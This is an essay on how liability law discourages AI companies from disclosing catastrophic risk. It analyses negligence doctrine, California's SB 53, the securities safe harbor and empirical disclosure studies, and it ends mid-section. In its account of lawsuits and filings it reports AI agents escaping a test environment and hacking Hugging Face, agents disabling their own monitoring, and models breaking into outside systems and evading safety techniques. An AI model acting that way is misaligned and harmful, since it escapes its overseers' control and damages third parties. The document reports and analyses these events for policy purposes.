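# Legal reforms to keep fear of liability from suppressing candor about catastrophic AI risk

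## How a candid risk statement becomes evidence against an AI company

Fear of lawsuits can discourage an AI company from saying what it knows or believes about the dangers of its products. American courts let an injured person use a company's own words against it, so a frank warning may help someone win damages years later. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of legal consequences keeps people from lawful and useful speech. Legislators and scholars have devised several kinds of rules that might reduce this effect. Some limit what a jury may hear or excuse honest mistakes. Others give immunity to companies that publish, compel them to report, protect employees who speak up, or make companies pay for harm regardless of what they knew.

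The problem is most serious for catastrophic risk, the risk that an AI model causes mass death or very large damage. California's statute sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, have most of the expertise on that risk. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that society therefore depends on these companies to find and understand the dangers, and that the prospect of lawsuits gives them a reason not to look too closely or tell anyone. Candor, in this debate, means saying frankly what one believes or has found about catastrophic risk, even when it reflects badly on one's own company.

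### Negligence, and what knowledge adds to it

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim money. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. California's standard jury instruction defines negligence as a failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm. The plaintiff must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by acting less carefully than a reasonable developer would have, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss the law compensates.

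Foreseeability matters to both duty and breach, because nobody can guard against a harm that no reasonable person would have expected. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that foreseeability will be the difficult part of a case over AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, since they may do harm in ways that are hard to predict. If an executive has publicly described the very harm that later occurs, the plaintiff can prove foreseeability more easily. Expertise also raises the level of care that a court expects. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares developers with the tugboat owner in a 1930s case who had not fitted radios that would have received storm warnings. On this argument, a developer that ignores warning signs in its own files is in a worse position than the tugboat owner, who lacked the means of knowing about the danger.

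Knowledge plays a similar role in a failure-to-warn claim, where the plaintiff says that the company knew of a danger, or should have known of it (constructive knowledge), and did not tell her. The suits over suicides that followed conversations with ChatGPT include such claims. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes one in which the plaintiffs allege "actual and constructive knowledge" of the risks in the chatbot's humanlike design.

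A candid statement may do the speaker more harm on punitive damages than on foreseeability. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually for malice or for consciously disregarding a known danger. California's punitive damages statute requires clear and convincing evidence, and the plaintiff must trace the guilty state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent of the corporation. A junior engineer's worries do not meet that test by themselves, but a chief executive's might if the company then went ahead without precautions. Ramakrishnan writes that, for this reason, a record of risk investigation "creates attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys," even though the same record may also show that the company was diligent.

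Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it took reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbor's pet tiger and rubble from dynamite blasting. Plaintiffs in the current chatbot suits plead both strict products liability and negligence, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), but American courts have not settled whether software is a product. To win compensation under strict liability, a plaintiff would not need to prove what the company foresaw, though she might still want to prove it to win punitive damages.

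### A worked example

The standard way to make "reasonable care" more precise comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard, Hand compared three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if

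B < P × L.

Now suppose that a frontier developer decided against a $200 million safeguard, and that one of its executives had put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1%. The expected loss is 0.01 × $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is five times the safeguard's cost. The plaintiff would not have to estimate P herself, because she could use the executive's figure.

She could still win without that statement. At these figures, P only has to exceed 0.2%, the point where the expected loss equals $200 million. But she would have to prove that with test results, earlier incidents or expert testimony, and Ramakrishnan points out that experts may be hard to find. Former employees of the frontier companies founded many of the leading independent testing organizations and make up most of their staff. Some probably still hold stock in those companies, and the organizations rely on the companies'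 goodwill for access to models.

The example favors the plaintiff too much because it assumes the safeguard removes the risk completely, which few safeguards do. The cost should be compared with the *reduction* in expected loss. A safeguard that lowers the probability from 1% to 0.9% saves $100 million in expectation and is not worth $200 million. Leaving it out would look negligent only if it brought the risk below 0.8%, and the executive's 1% estimate gives no information about that. The estimate is also uncertain. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about extinction from AI, said in testimony reported in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* that it is "very difficult" to put a reliable percentage on the risk. California's general negligence instruction describes a reasonably careful person and contains no formula, so the 1% would probably influence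 jurors more as a sign of what the company believed than as an input to a calculation.

The company's better answer, I[...]

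## Signs that fear of liability makes AI companies say less

It is hard to establish whether AI companies withhold warnings because they might later be used in court, since a warning nobody gave leaves no record. The best evidence comes from the autumn of 2026, when California used OpenAI's own statements against it in a lawsuit and Anthropic had to describe its dangers to prospective investors.

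### California's complaint against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment. For about two and a half days, they attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, started investigating OpenAI after the attack. He sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which roughly means a danger to the community at large. He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also wants the judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices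 he calls risky.

The complaint draws on many of the places where a company might be candid. To argue that the attack was predictable, Bonta notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also cites published findings. Boone mentions an early October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had managed to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later on how models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta also cites OpenAI's admission, in its answers to his office, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He quotes current and former employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term."

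These statements hurt OpenAI in different ways. Only those made before July can show what the company foresaw in July. The October and November reports came later and matter more to whether the danger continues, and so to whether a judge should order changes. The employees' words appear in a passage about the need for stronger controls. That leaves the older warnings as proof of foreseeability, but Bonta will hardly need them if he can prove two stronger allegations: that OpenAI left safeguards off the models it was testing, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out and were misusing other organizations' resources.

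OpenAI's reassurances may hurt it more than its warnings. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public by saying its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight. The years of warnings strengthen that accusation, since they suggest that OpenAI understood the danger when it claimed to have contained it. A company lawyer who studied the complaint would probably cut the reassurances first, and might then cut the warnings too, because the two are more damaging together.

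Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. He says the company answered subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, leads with this accusation of obstruction.

So silence can also hurt a company, but later than a warning can. A plaintiff can use a warning as soon as the company publishes it. OpenAI's reticence became a grievance only after the state had started asking questions, following an attack that OpenAI learned about from Hugging Face. If a company has no accident, its silence does it no harm unless a statute requires it to report.

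By Bonta's account, the company answered the subpoena by handing over what anyone could already read and guarding the rest. Fear of liability could explain this, but so could a dispute over the subpoena's scope, or an effort to protect trade secrets or keep unrepaired security flaws from circulating. The figure of 80 is also hard to interpret, because it depends on what OpenAI and the state each count as losing control. A brief escape that harmed nobody might count for one purpose and not for another. A difference between that figure and a public tally would therefore be weak evidence of concealment unless both used the same definition.

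Bonta's claims in the complaint are accusations that no judge or jury had weighed when he filed them. He makes them on "information and belief", which means he believes them but doesn't claim to know them first-hand. The attack is not in doubt, because OpenAI announced it on July 21 and described how its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The dispute is over whether the company should have foreseen the attack and whether it deceived anyone.

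Responding for OpenAI, spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the state appeared to be singling the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since the attack, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The case could encourage candor if a judge treats those reports as a sign of responsible conduct, but other developers may disclose less if they see the reports used mainly as evidence against OpenAI.

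### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. American companies must publish such a document before they first sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in the filing's section on risks. The next longest risk section in the comparison has 50,400 words, and Meta's has 15,600.

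Some of the contents are specific and unflattering. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and looked at someone's personal information. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes an admission that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." Anthropic also told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

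The filing's language becomes more distant on human extinction. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the main sentence in full. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers," and says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and run it with appropriate safeguards. The sentence does not attribute the concern to anyone in particular or include a probability. Yet Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

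In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the filing evasive. He objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Mills calls the same filing "unusually candid," but the two are partly judging different things. Mills was struck by how much Anthropic included, while Mowshowitz compared the filing with what the company's people say elsewhere, which is the better test for a chilling effect. However, he thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible, which is a way of appealing to investors and has little to do with lawsuits.

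The most direct evidence about liability is a short phrase in Anthropic's IPO filing, which warns shareholders that the company's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The warning shows that Anthropic sees the danger described by Ramakrishnan and other legal scholars and considers it serious enough to mention, but not that anyone there has held back a statement as a result. Risk factors list things that could happen, including many that the company does nothing about.

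A prospectus is also an unlikely place for a company to say less, because securities law punishes omissions. Investors can sue over a risk that the company left out, and the safe harbor for predictions does not cover initial public offerings. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) attributes the warning simply to securities law, which requires companies to tell buyers what could go wrong. A cautious lawyer will therefore include nearly every risk, in wording that commits the company to as little as possible. The result would be long and full of unattributed concerns, much like the document Anthropic filed. The finance professor Jay Ritter observes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common in any case. Liability may have led Anthropic to disclose more risks while making its view of the worst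 one harder to find.

Chakravorti also objects that the prospectus presents catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. It mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of their skills. Disclosure rules written for shareholders produce candor about what matters to shareholders, and may never require a company to disclose a risk that falls entirely on outsiders.

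### Lawyers who edit research

Accounts from people who watched a lawyer change or stop a warning would be better evidence, and one comes from Google. In February 2021, Reuters reported on an internal email by Nicholas Carlini, a Google research scientist who had helped write a paper on how large language models can leak text from their training data. According to the email, Google's lawyers had required the researchers to replace "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks," and to delete the word "breach." Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone and said they had edited it thoroughly because they found legal terms used inaccurately.

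Both versions could be true. "Breach" has a legal meaning, and a plaintiff's attorney would find it useful in a company's own paper. Google's explanation is less convincing for the change involving "dangers," which has no such technical meaning. The paper still came out with its central finding intact, so the lawyers affected its wording more than its substance. It also concerned privacy and copyright, where lawsuits were an immediate prospect, rather than mass death.

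Few first-hand accounts of this kind are public, and fewer still deal with catastrophic risk. Attorney–client privilege lets a company withhold the legal advice it receives, and an employee who reveals that advice may be breaking a duty of confidence. The number of public accounts is therefore little evidence of how often lawyers edit safety reports.

Meta offers the closest comparison, because some of its lawyers' advice became public. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls' body image. The leak led to congressional hearings, and plaintiffs later relied on Meta's research in lawsuits. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former employees had given Congress documents about what followed. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had begun to screen, edit and sometimes veto research on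 the safety of young people in virtual reality. In a November 2021 presentation, lawyers suggested that researchers could reduce the risk of sensitive research by doing it under attorney–client privilege, or by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal."

Two of the researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified about this to a Senate subcommittee. Meta replied that the allegations rested on a few examples chosen to fit a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. Those approvals are evidence that Meta kept doing research, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that lawyers shaped what researchers looked for and wrote down.

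In a related dispute, Yvonne Williams, a trial judge in Washington, D.C., decided in October 2025 that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain communications between its lawyers and researchers in a suit over harm to young users. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the protection when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. She referred to advice that researchers "remove" or "block" material to limit the company's liability. Meta disagreed, called the discussions routine and said that nobody had deleted findings. The ruling did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone, and the exception requires much less proof than a verdict.

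The Meta episode is informative for AI because the lawyers gave their reason. The advice about privilege and vocabulary makes sense as a response to litigation, but much less sense as a way to protect technology from competitors. It also affected work before the publication stage. A researcher who expects a veto may never run the study, and then the company itself does not learn about the danger, which is the outcome Ramakrishnan fears most.

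Still, two differences suggest that fear of liability affects research on catastrophic risk less than it affected Meta's research. Meta's researchers were studying harm to existing users, many of whom could sue. No frontier model has yet caused a mass-casualty disaster, so the lawsuit that would use a developer's warnings is more distant and may never come. Developers also need to know how their models misbehave to make them work, whereas Meta could sell advertisements without studying teenagers' distress. The first difference may be shrinking now that attacks like the one on Hugging Face have given states and companies something to sue over.

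### Companies that keep warning, and other reasons for silence

AI leaders still talk about extinction, which they would have stopped doing years ago if fear of liability were overwhelming. In September 2026, while lawyers were already working on the share offering, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused frontier labs of "gambling with our lives." A colleague then publicly put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). More strikingly, OpenAI published its findings about agents disabling their monitoring while the state was investigating the company, and within weeks the state included them in its complaint.

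These examples are evidence against the claim that liability has silenced the industry, but weaker evidence against the claim that it has made companies less specific. "AI could kill everyone" is about a whole technology and an uncertain future, and every competitor could say the same. A memo recording that a named model had a known fault and that a named manager released it anyway would be far more useful to a plaintiff. A company worried about liability would probably avoid writing such memos long before it stopped giving general warnings, so it could warn publicly about extinction while saying little about its recent test results.

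General warnings can also be good for business. An article by The State of AI argues that for years, talking about existential risk did Anthropic little harm, because it set the company apart as careful and helped it recruit. If so, Anthropic's leaders may have kept talking because the benefits outweighed the legal risk, and that risk could still have suppressed less flattering statements.

Companies often hold back for reasons unconnected with lawsuits, and competition is the best documented of these. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers. Current and former staff described a six-month embargo on strategically important work about generative AI, and a reluctance to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals. Such a rule can cover a safety finding even when no one is thinking about lawsuits.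 Companies also hold back to protect trade secrets, since a full account of how a model escaped its testing environment may reveal how the company trains and tests its models. That account may also teach other people how to repeat the attack.

Concern about scaring investors may plausibly explain the cautious tone that Mowshowitz dislikes, though investors do not seem to have been easily scared. Direct Message News reports that Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November, and that its shares closed the first day 17% above the offer price, three weeks after the warnings became public. It is impossible to tell from one sale whether blunter warnings would have lowered the price.

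Anthropic may worry more about politics than about liability. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company tells investors that its public positions and its executives' statements have drawn criticism from influential political figures. It lists possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. President Trump had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September. The company says it still expects to keep speaking about AI policy.

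A rule that kept safety statements out of civil trials would do nothing about those consequences. Some pressures also combine politics, competition and law, as when leaders' calls for a slowdown drew an antitrust suit. So even when a company is clearly saying less, the reason may be one that liability reform can't remove.

### Evidence that would isolate the effect of liability

The most useful evidence is probably inside the companies. Competition, investors and politics mainly give a company reasons to be careful in public, but discovery reaches internal documents, so it gives the company a reason to be careful in private too. If engineers describe a dangerous test result bluntly on the phone but vaguely in email, or if lawyers ask to be copied in on safety discussions that involve no legal question, the most likely cause is fear of liability, and the main alternative is fear of leaks.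 The presentation at Meta was evidence of this kind. Drafts of safety reports from before and after legal review, with the lawyers' reasons attached, would be better evidence. A developer could give them to an outside researcher, but it would risk losing privilege over them.

An anonymous survey would be cheaper. Researchers could ask current and former safety staff about the last time they left an unfavorable finding out of a document, who made the decision, and what reason that person gave. Staff may not know the real reason, and those with grievances might be the most eager to answer. Still, even a rough estimate of how often lawyers' objections were the stated reason, compared with commercial objections, would be better evidence than a handful of news stories.

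Researchers could also compare safety reports from before and after California's lawsuit. Suppose independent readers counted the unfavorable findings in each developer's reports, and OpenAI's average fell from ten before November 2026 to six afterwards, while other developers' average fell from ten to eight. Subtracting the other developers' decline from OpenAI's would attribute two of OpenAI's four lost findings to the suit. The true effect might be larger, because the other developers may also have reported less for fear of being sued next. There are also so few frontier developers that a policy change at one of them could outweigh any effect of the suit.

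Researchers could isolate the effect of liability more cleanly if a state barred plaintiffs from using published safety reports as evidence but left executives' interviews unprotected. Competition, investors and politics would still affect both, so if the reports became franker while the interviews stayed the same, that would suggest fear of liability had held the reports back. Researchers would have to check that companies had not moved their frankest remarks from interviews into the reports, which would tell the public nothing new.

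## Good-faith exceptions to bans on misleading statements

A company may fear punishment for an honest mistake about risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) forbids frontier developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk but excuses statements that were honest and reasonable. This exception helps a developer that turns out to be wrong, but it does not stop an injured person from using a developer's correct warning to prove that the developer knew of the danger.

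### What SB 53 prohibits

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), frontier developers "shall not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" arising from their models, or about how they manage that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead about whether it follows its safety framework, the document in which it must explain its approach to catastrophic risk. Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances."

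The act applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, can be fined. The fine depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban on misleading statements about risk, but the act sets no penalty for violating it.

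The ban applies to exaggeration as well as false reassurance. It appears to cover an interview or a confidential summary sent to the state, since it is not limited to published documents. It is less clear whether an internal email could count. The act also leaves open when an executive's personal opinion becomes a statement by the company.

Some of the most alarming statements by AI leaders are probably outside the ban. The ban concerns statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's own frontier models, and the act defines catastrophic risk as mass casualties or damage from a single incident involving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from control. A chief executive who predicts that AI in general will gradually push humanity aside has not clearly made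 a statement about catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

### How the exception got into the bill

The July 2025 version had no good-faith exception. The California Chamber of Commerce and allied technology trade groups complained that the ban had no intent standard. They wanted it to cover only statements made "intentionally," or at least "intentionally or recklessly" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

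The committee's amendments that month took a different approach, extending the ban to statements about a developer's compliance with its own safety protocol and making the size of the fine depend partly on the speaker's state of mind. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody would have cost up to $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first offense. A repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe would have cost up to $10 million.

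By September 5, legislators had dropped those tiers, cut the maximum fine to $1 million and added the exception. In a September analysis, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exception among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 29 to 8 on September 13, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025).

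The enacted wording protects developers less than the business groups' proposal would have. Suppose a developer sincerely announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but has skipped the test that would have shown otherwise. Under the proposal, the attorney general would have had to prove that the developer meant to mislead people or recklessly ignored the chance that it was wrong. The enacted wording also requires the statement to be reasonable, so a developer that skipped the test may have broken the law even though it spoke in good faith.

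The reasonableness condition could help a developer whose framework is ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to keep its own safety commitments when it released a new coding model. If a developer facing such an accusation had told the public it was complying, it could defend that statement by showing that the framework was unclear and that it had read the text honestly and reasonably. This would not excuse a breach of the framework itself, because SB 53 penalizes large developers separately for such breaches and the good-faith exception covers only statements.

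### Whether the ban rewards silence

Soon after Newsom signed the bill, readers of an online explainer, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, argued about whether the ban would make companies say less. One objected that companies would have a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, since any statement about it might later be judged misleading. Another pointed to the good-faith exception and guessed that bad faith would be hard to prove in court. The first reader replied that saying nothing was probably even safer. This reader also thought the pressure to stay silent would be worst for opinions far from the mainstream, and compared this with the early discussion of COVID-19.

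If a judge or jury decides whether a statement was "reasonable" by what most experts believed at the time, the exception protects conventional estimates better than unusual ones, and early warnings are often unusual. A developer could reduce this danger by writing down its evidence before it speaks, so that it can later show why the estimate made sense. SB 53 does not specify who has to prove that a statement was reasonable. If courts put that burden on the developer, the difficulty of proving bad faith would protect the developer less.

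In the main reply, a contributor writing as tlevin agreed that the ban would be a problem if it were the bill's only provision, but noted that SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Companies can't avoid the ban by withholding these documents, so the penalty for falsehood makes the documents more trustworthy. The critic accepted that this might make the bill beneficial overall, but maintained that companies would still have an incentive to stay silent in voluntary communications such as podcasts and blog posts.

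Both are right, but about different kinds of candor. The reply works for published safety reports and for the confidential summaries that large developers send to the state, as long as the law requires those documents to be reasonably detailed. tlevin thought it probably did, but was waiting to see how the state applied it. The reply doesn't work for leaders' public remarks, which are voluntary, or for the smaller frontier developers. Those developers must publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses, but they don't have to summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk. They can stay silent on the subject until they have a critical safety incident to report.

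Still, the ban probably gives companies little reason to stay silent. The fine is small, only the attorney general can seek it, and an honest speaker with some evidence has a defense. A company lawyer who advises a chief executive not to discuss catastrophe on a podcast is more likely to be worried about other kinds of lawsuits.

### One sentence in two lawsuits

Suppose the chief executive of a large frontier developer says of its next model, "We think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe."

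In the first case, the attorney general accuses the company of misleading the public. It is hard to show that a probability was false, because a 10% estimate may have been fair whether or not the model later causes a disaster. The attorney general would therefore need evidence of what the company believed and why, for example that its safety team had put the figure at 40%, or that the executive invented the number when no one had made an estimate. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the Supreme Court decided that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the speaker omits facts about its basis that they would expect to hear. A California court might reason similarly about SB 53. If the company honestly held the opinion and had reasonable grounds for it, the exception applies, and the company wins even if later research shows that the true risk was 1%.

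If the model causes the disaster, the victims could sue for negligence, arguing that the statement was true and the company released the model anyway. The good-faith exception would not protect the company from that claim, because it limits only SB 53's own ban. The legislature also stated that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." California's attorney general relied on older laws of this kind when he sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

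The sincerity and evidence that protect a statement from the attorney general make it more damaging in a lawsuit by victims. To use the exception, the company must show that it really believed the risk was 10% and that its evidence supported the figure. That showing would also help the victims, since a well-founded belief in a danger is close to the definition of foreseeability. In discovery, the victims would ask for the same internal assessments that the company would use to defend itself against the attorney general.

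| What the company says about a risk it puts at 10% | Under SB 53's ban | In the victims' lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| "10%," with good evidence | Lawful, even if the estimate proves wrong | Strong evidence that it knew |
| "10%," sincerely but with no basis | Possible violation | Evidence that it knew, though weaker |
| "Negligible" | Violation, if the attorney general can prove what it believed | Internal documents may prove knowledge, and the reassurance looks like deceit |
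| Nothing | Lawful, unless a report was due | Victims must prove knowledge some other way |

For a company that worries only about SB 53, answering honestly is about as safe as staying silent. Silence is more attractive if the company also worries about lawsuits by victims, although it becomes dangerous if internal documents show what the company believed.

SB 53's wording may add slightly to the problem. The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm. A developer that reports such a risk from its model in the statute's terms has described the danger as foreseeable, and a plaintiff would point this out. Courts might decide that "foreseeable" means something different in a negligence case, but a careful drafter would notice the overlap and might write about "capabilities" instead.

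### The safe harbor for company forecasts

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when companies complained that shareholders sued them whenever a forecast failed. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as earnings projections or management's plans. A company has two main ways to defeat an investor's lawsuit over such a statement.

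A company can defeat an investor's claim that a forecast was misleading by showing that it labeled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful cautionary language, naming the important factors that could make the result turn out differently. A general warning that the future is uncertain does not qualify. The company also wins if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. For a company's own statement, the investor must prove that an executive officer who made or approved it knew this.

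*Slayton v. American Express*, a 2010 federal appeals court decision, shows how the two defenses differ. In May 2001 American Express predicted that its losses on risky bonds would be substantially lower for the rest of the year. In July it announced a charge of $826 million. The judges found the company's warnings too vague to count as meaningful, but the investors still lost because they had not alleged facts showing that the company actually knew its forecast was false.

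The federal rule therefore protects more statements than California's. Its actual-knowledge test protects a careless forecast if the speaker believed it, whereas SB 53 also requires the statement to be reasonable. Unlike SB 53, the federal cautionary-language route rewards a company for describing specific dangers. If California copied it, a developer could protect an optimistic safety claim by stating what could make it wrong, such as "our tests did not cover models working in large groups." Companies might also respond with long lists of warnings, as they do in prospectuses.

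However, the safe harbor would do little to protect a candid warning about catastrophe. An estimate of a 10% chance of disaster may not count as a forward-looking statement, since the legal definition mostly concerns finances and business plans. A report that a model disabled its monitoring last month isn't one, because it describes the past. The protection also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and it excludes initial public offerings such as Anthropic's.

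A more basic difficulty is that Congress wrote the 1995 law mainly to protect companies that make optimistic predictions. A warning such as "Our models may escape our control" could help a developer defend itself against shareholders who sue over its predictions of success. But the law does not prevent victims of an AI disaster from using the same warning as evidence in a negligence lawsuit.

### Evidence from shareholder lawsuits

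Economists have studied whether the risk of being sued makes companies disclose more or less, and their results look contradictory. The studies cover financial news rather than catastrophic risk, but they are the largest body of data on how litigation affects companies' candor.

The most direct test of the 1995 safe harbor is *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001). Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson examined 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies. In the first year after the law passed, more of these companies issued forecasts of earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was generally larger at companies that had been more likely to be sued, as one would expect if fear of liability had discouraged forecasts. But the law applied to every company at once, so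 the researchers had no similar companies outside it for comparison. The technology boom of those years may therefore explain part of the rise.

*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) compares what companies disclosed before and after 827 shareholder class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. The companies gave investors less information after they were sued, even though the safe harbor was in force throughout. The lawsuits may not account for the whole decline, because companies that attract lawsuits are often in difficulty, and that alone can make managers reluctant to predict anything.

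*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) uses a better natural experiment. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states adopted "universal demand" laws. These made it harder to bring derivative lawsuits, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf. Because states acted in different years, the study could compare companies under the new laws with companies not yet under them. Once lawsuits became harder to bring, companies issued more earnings forecasts, filed more voluntary announcements and wrote longer discussions of their results. This fits the theory that litigation discourages disclosure. But the effect was concentrated in companies where lawsuits had been an important way to discipline managers, so some may have disclosed more to reassure shareholders who had lost a means of control.

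Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*. They studied three legal changes that affected the risk of shareholder class actions, including a 1999 appeals court decision, *Silicon Graphics*, that made such lawsuits harder to bring in the western United States. They too compared affected companies with unaffected ones. Companies made fewer earnings forecasts when the risk of a class action fell and more when it rose.

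The most likely explanation is that the lawsuits punish different conduct. A typical class action alleges that managers hid bad news while investors kept buying shares at an inflated price, so damages grow with each day of silence. Suppose investors buy a million shares a day for $5 too much and hold them until the truth comes out. Disclosing the news 20 trading days earlier would spare the company $100 million in potential damages. A derivative lawsuit usually concerns how directors ran the company, and a frank forecast may only give the shareholder something to quote. Rogers and Van Buskirk also studied class actions, but plaintiffs had just used their companies' own disclosures against them. Those companies' managers may have learned to avoid the kinds of statements that had caused trouble, whereas a change in the general risk of litigation led other companies to release bad news sooner.

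A negligence suit over an AI disaster resembles the derivative suit more closely. The victims' damages depend on their injuries, and an earlier warning reduces those only if the company or someone else acts on it. People near a power station that an AI model attacks could do little with a developer's 10% estimate. A warning helps the company more when its own customers sue, because they can decide not to use the product, and the warning may defeat a claim that the company failed to warn them.

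None of these four studies measures how frankly companies disclose bad news, and counting forecasts may miss the most likely kind of chilling effect in AI. Skinner's *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994) examined 93 NASDAQ-listed companies and found that they gave advance notice of about 25% of their large negative earnings surprises, compared with less than 10% of other results. Skinner attributed this partly to fear of lawsuits. But good news tended to come as a figure or a range for the year's earnings, while bad news tended to come as a description in words. If AI companies behave the same way, legal pressure could produce more warnings with fewer numbers in them. SB 53's exception does little to counter that, since a vague warning is harder to prove false and less useful to a plaintiff.

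## Keeping safety disclosures out of evidence

A company whose warning proves right needs a different protection from the good-faith exception, which helps companies whose warnings were wrong. A legislature can provide it by keeping safety disclosures from the jury, without changing negligence law. Victims could still sue and win, but they would have to prove what the company knew with other evidence. Lawmakers have written such rules for repairs, plane crashes, hospital errors and the year 2000 computer bug, though researchers have rarely measured whether the rules made anyone more candid.

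### Four kinds of protection

Suppose a developer writes to a regulator, "In March our model switched off its own monitoring during a test, and it could do so again after release." The model later does so again, people die, and their families sue. A legislature could protect that report in four ways.

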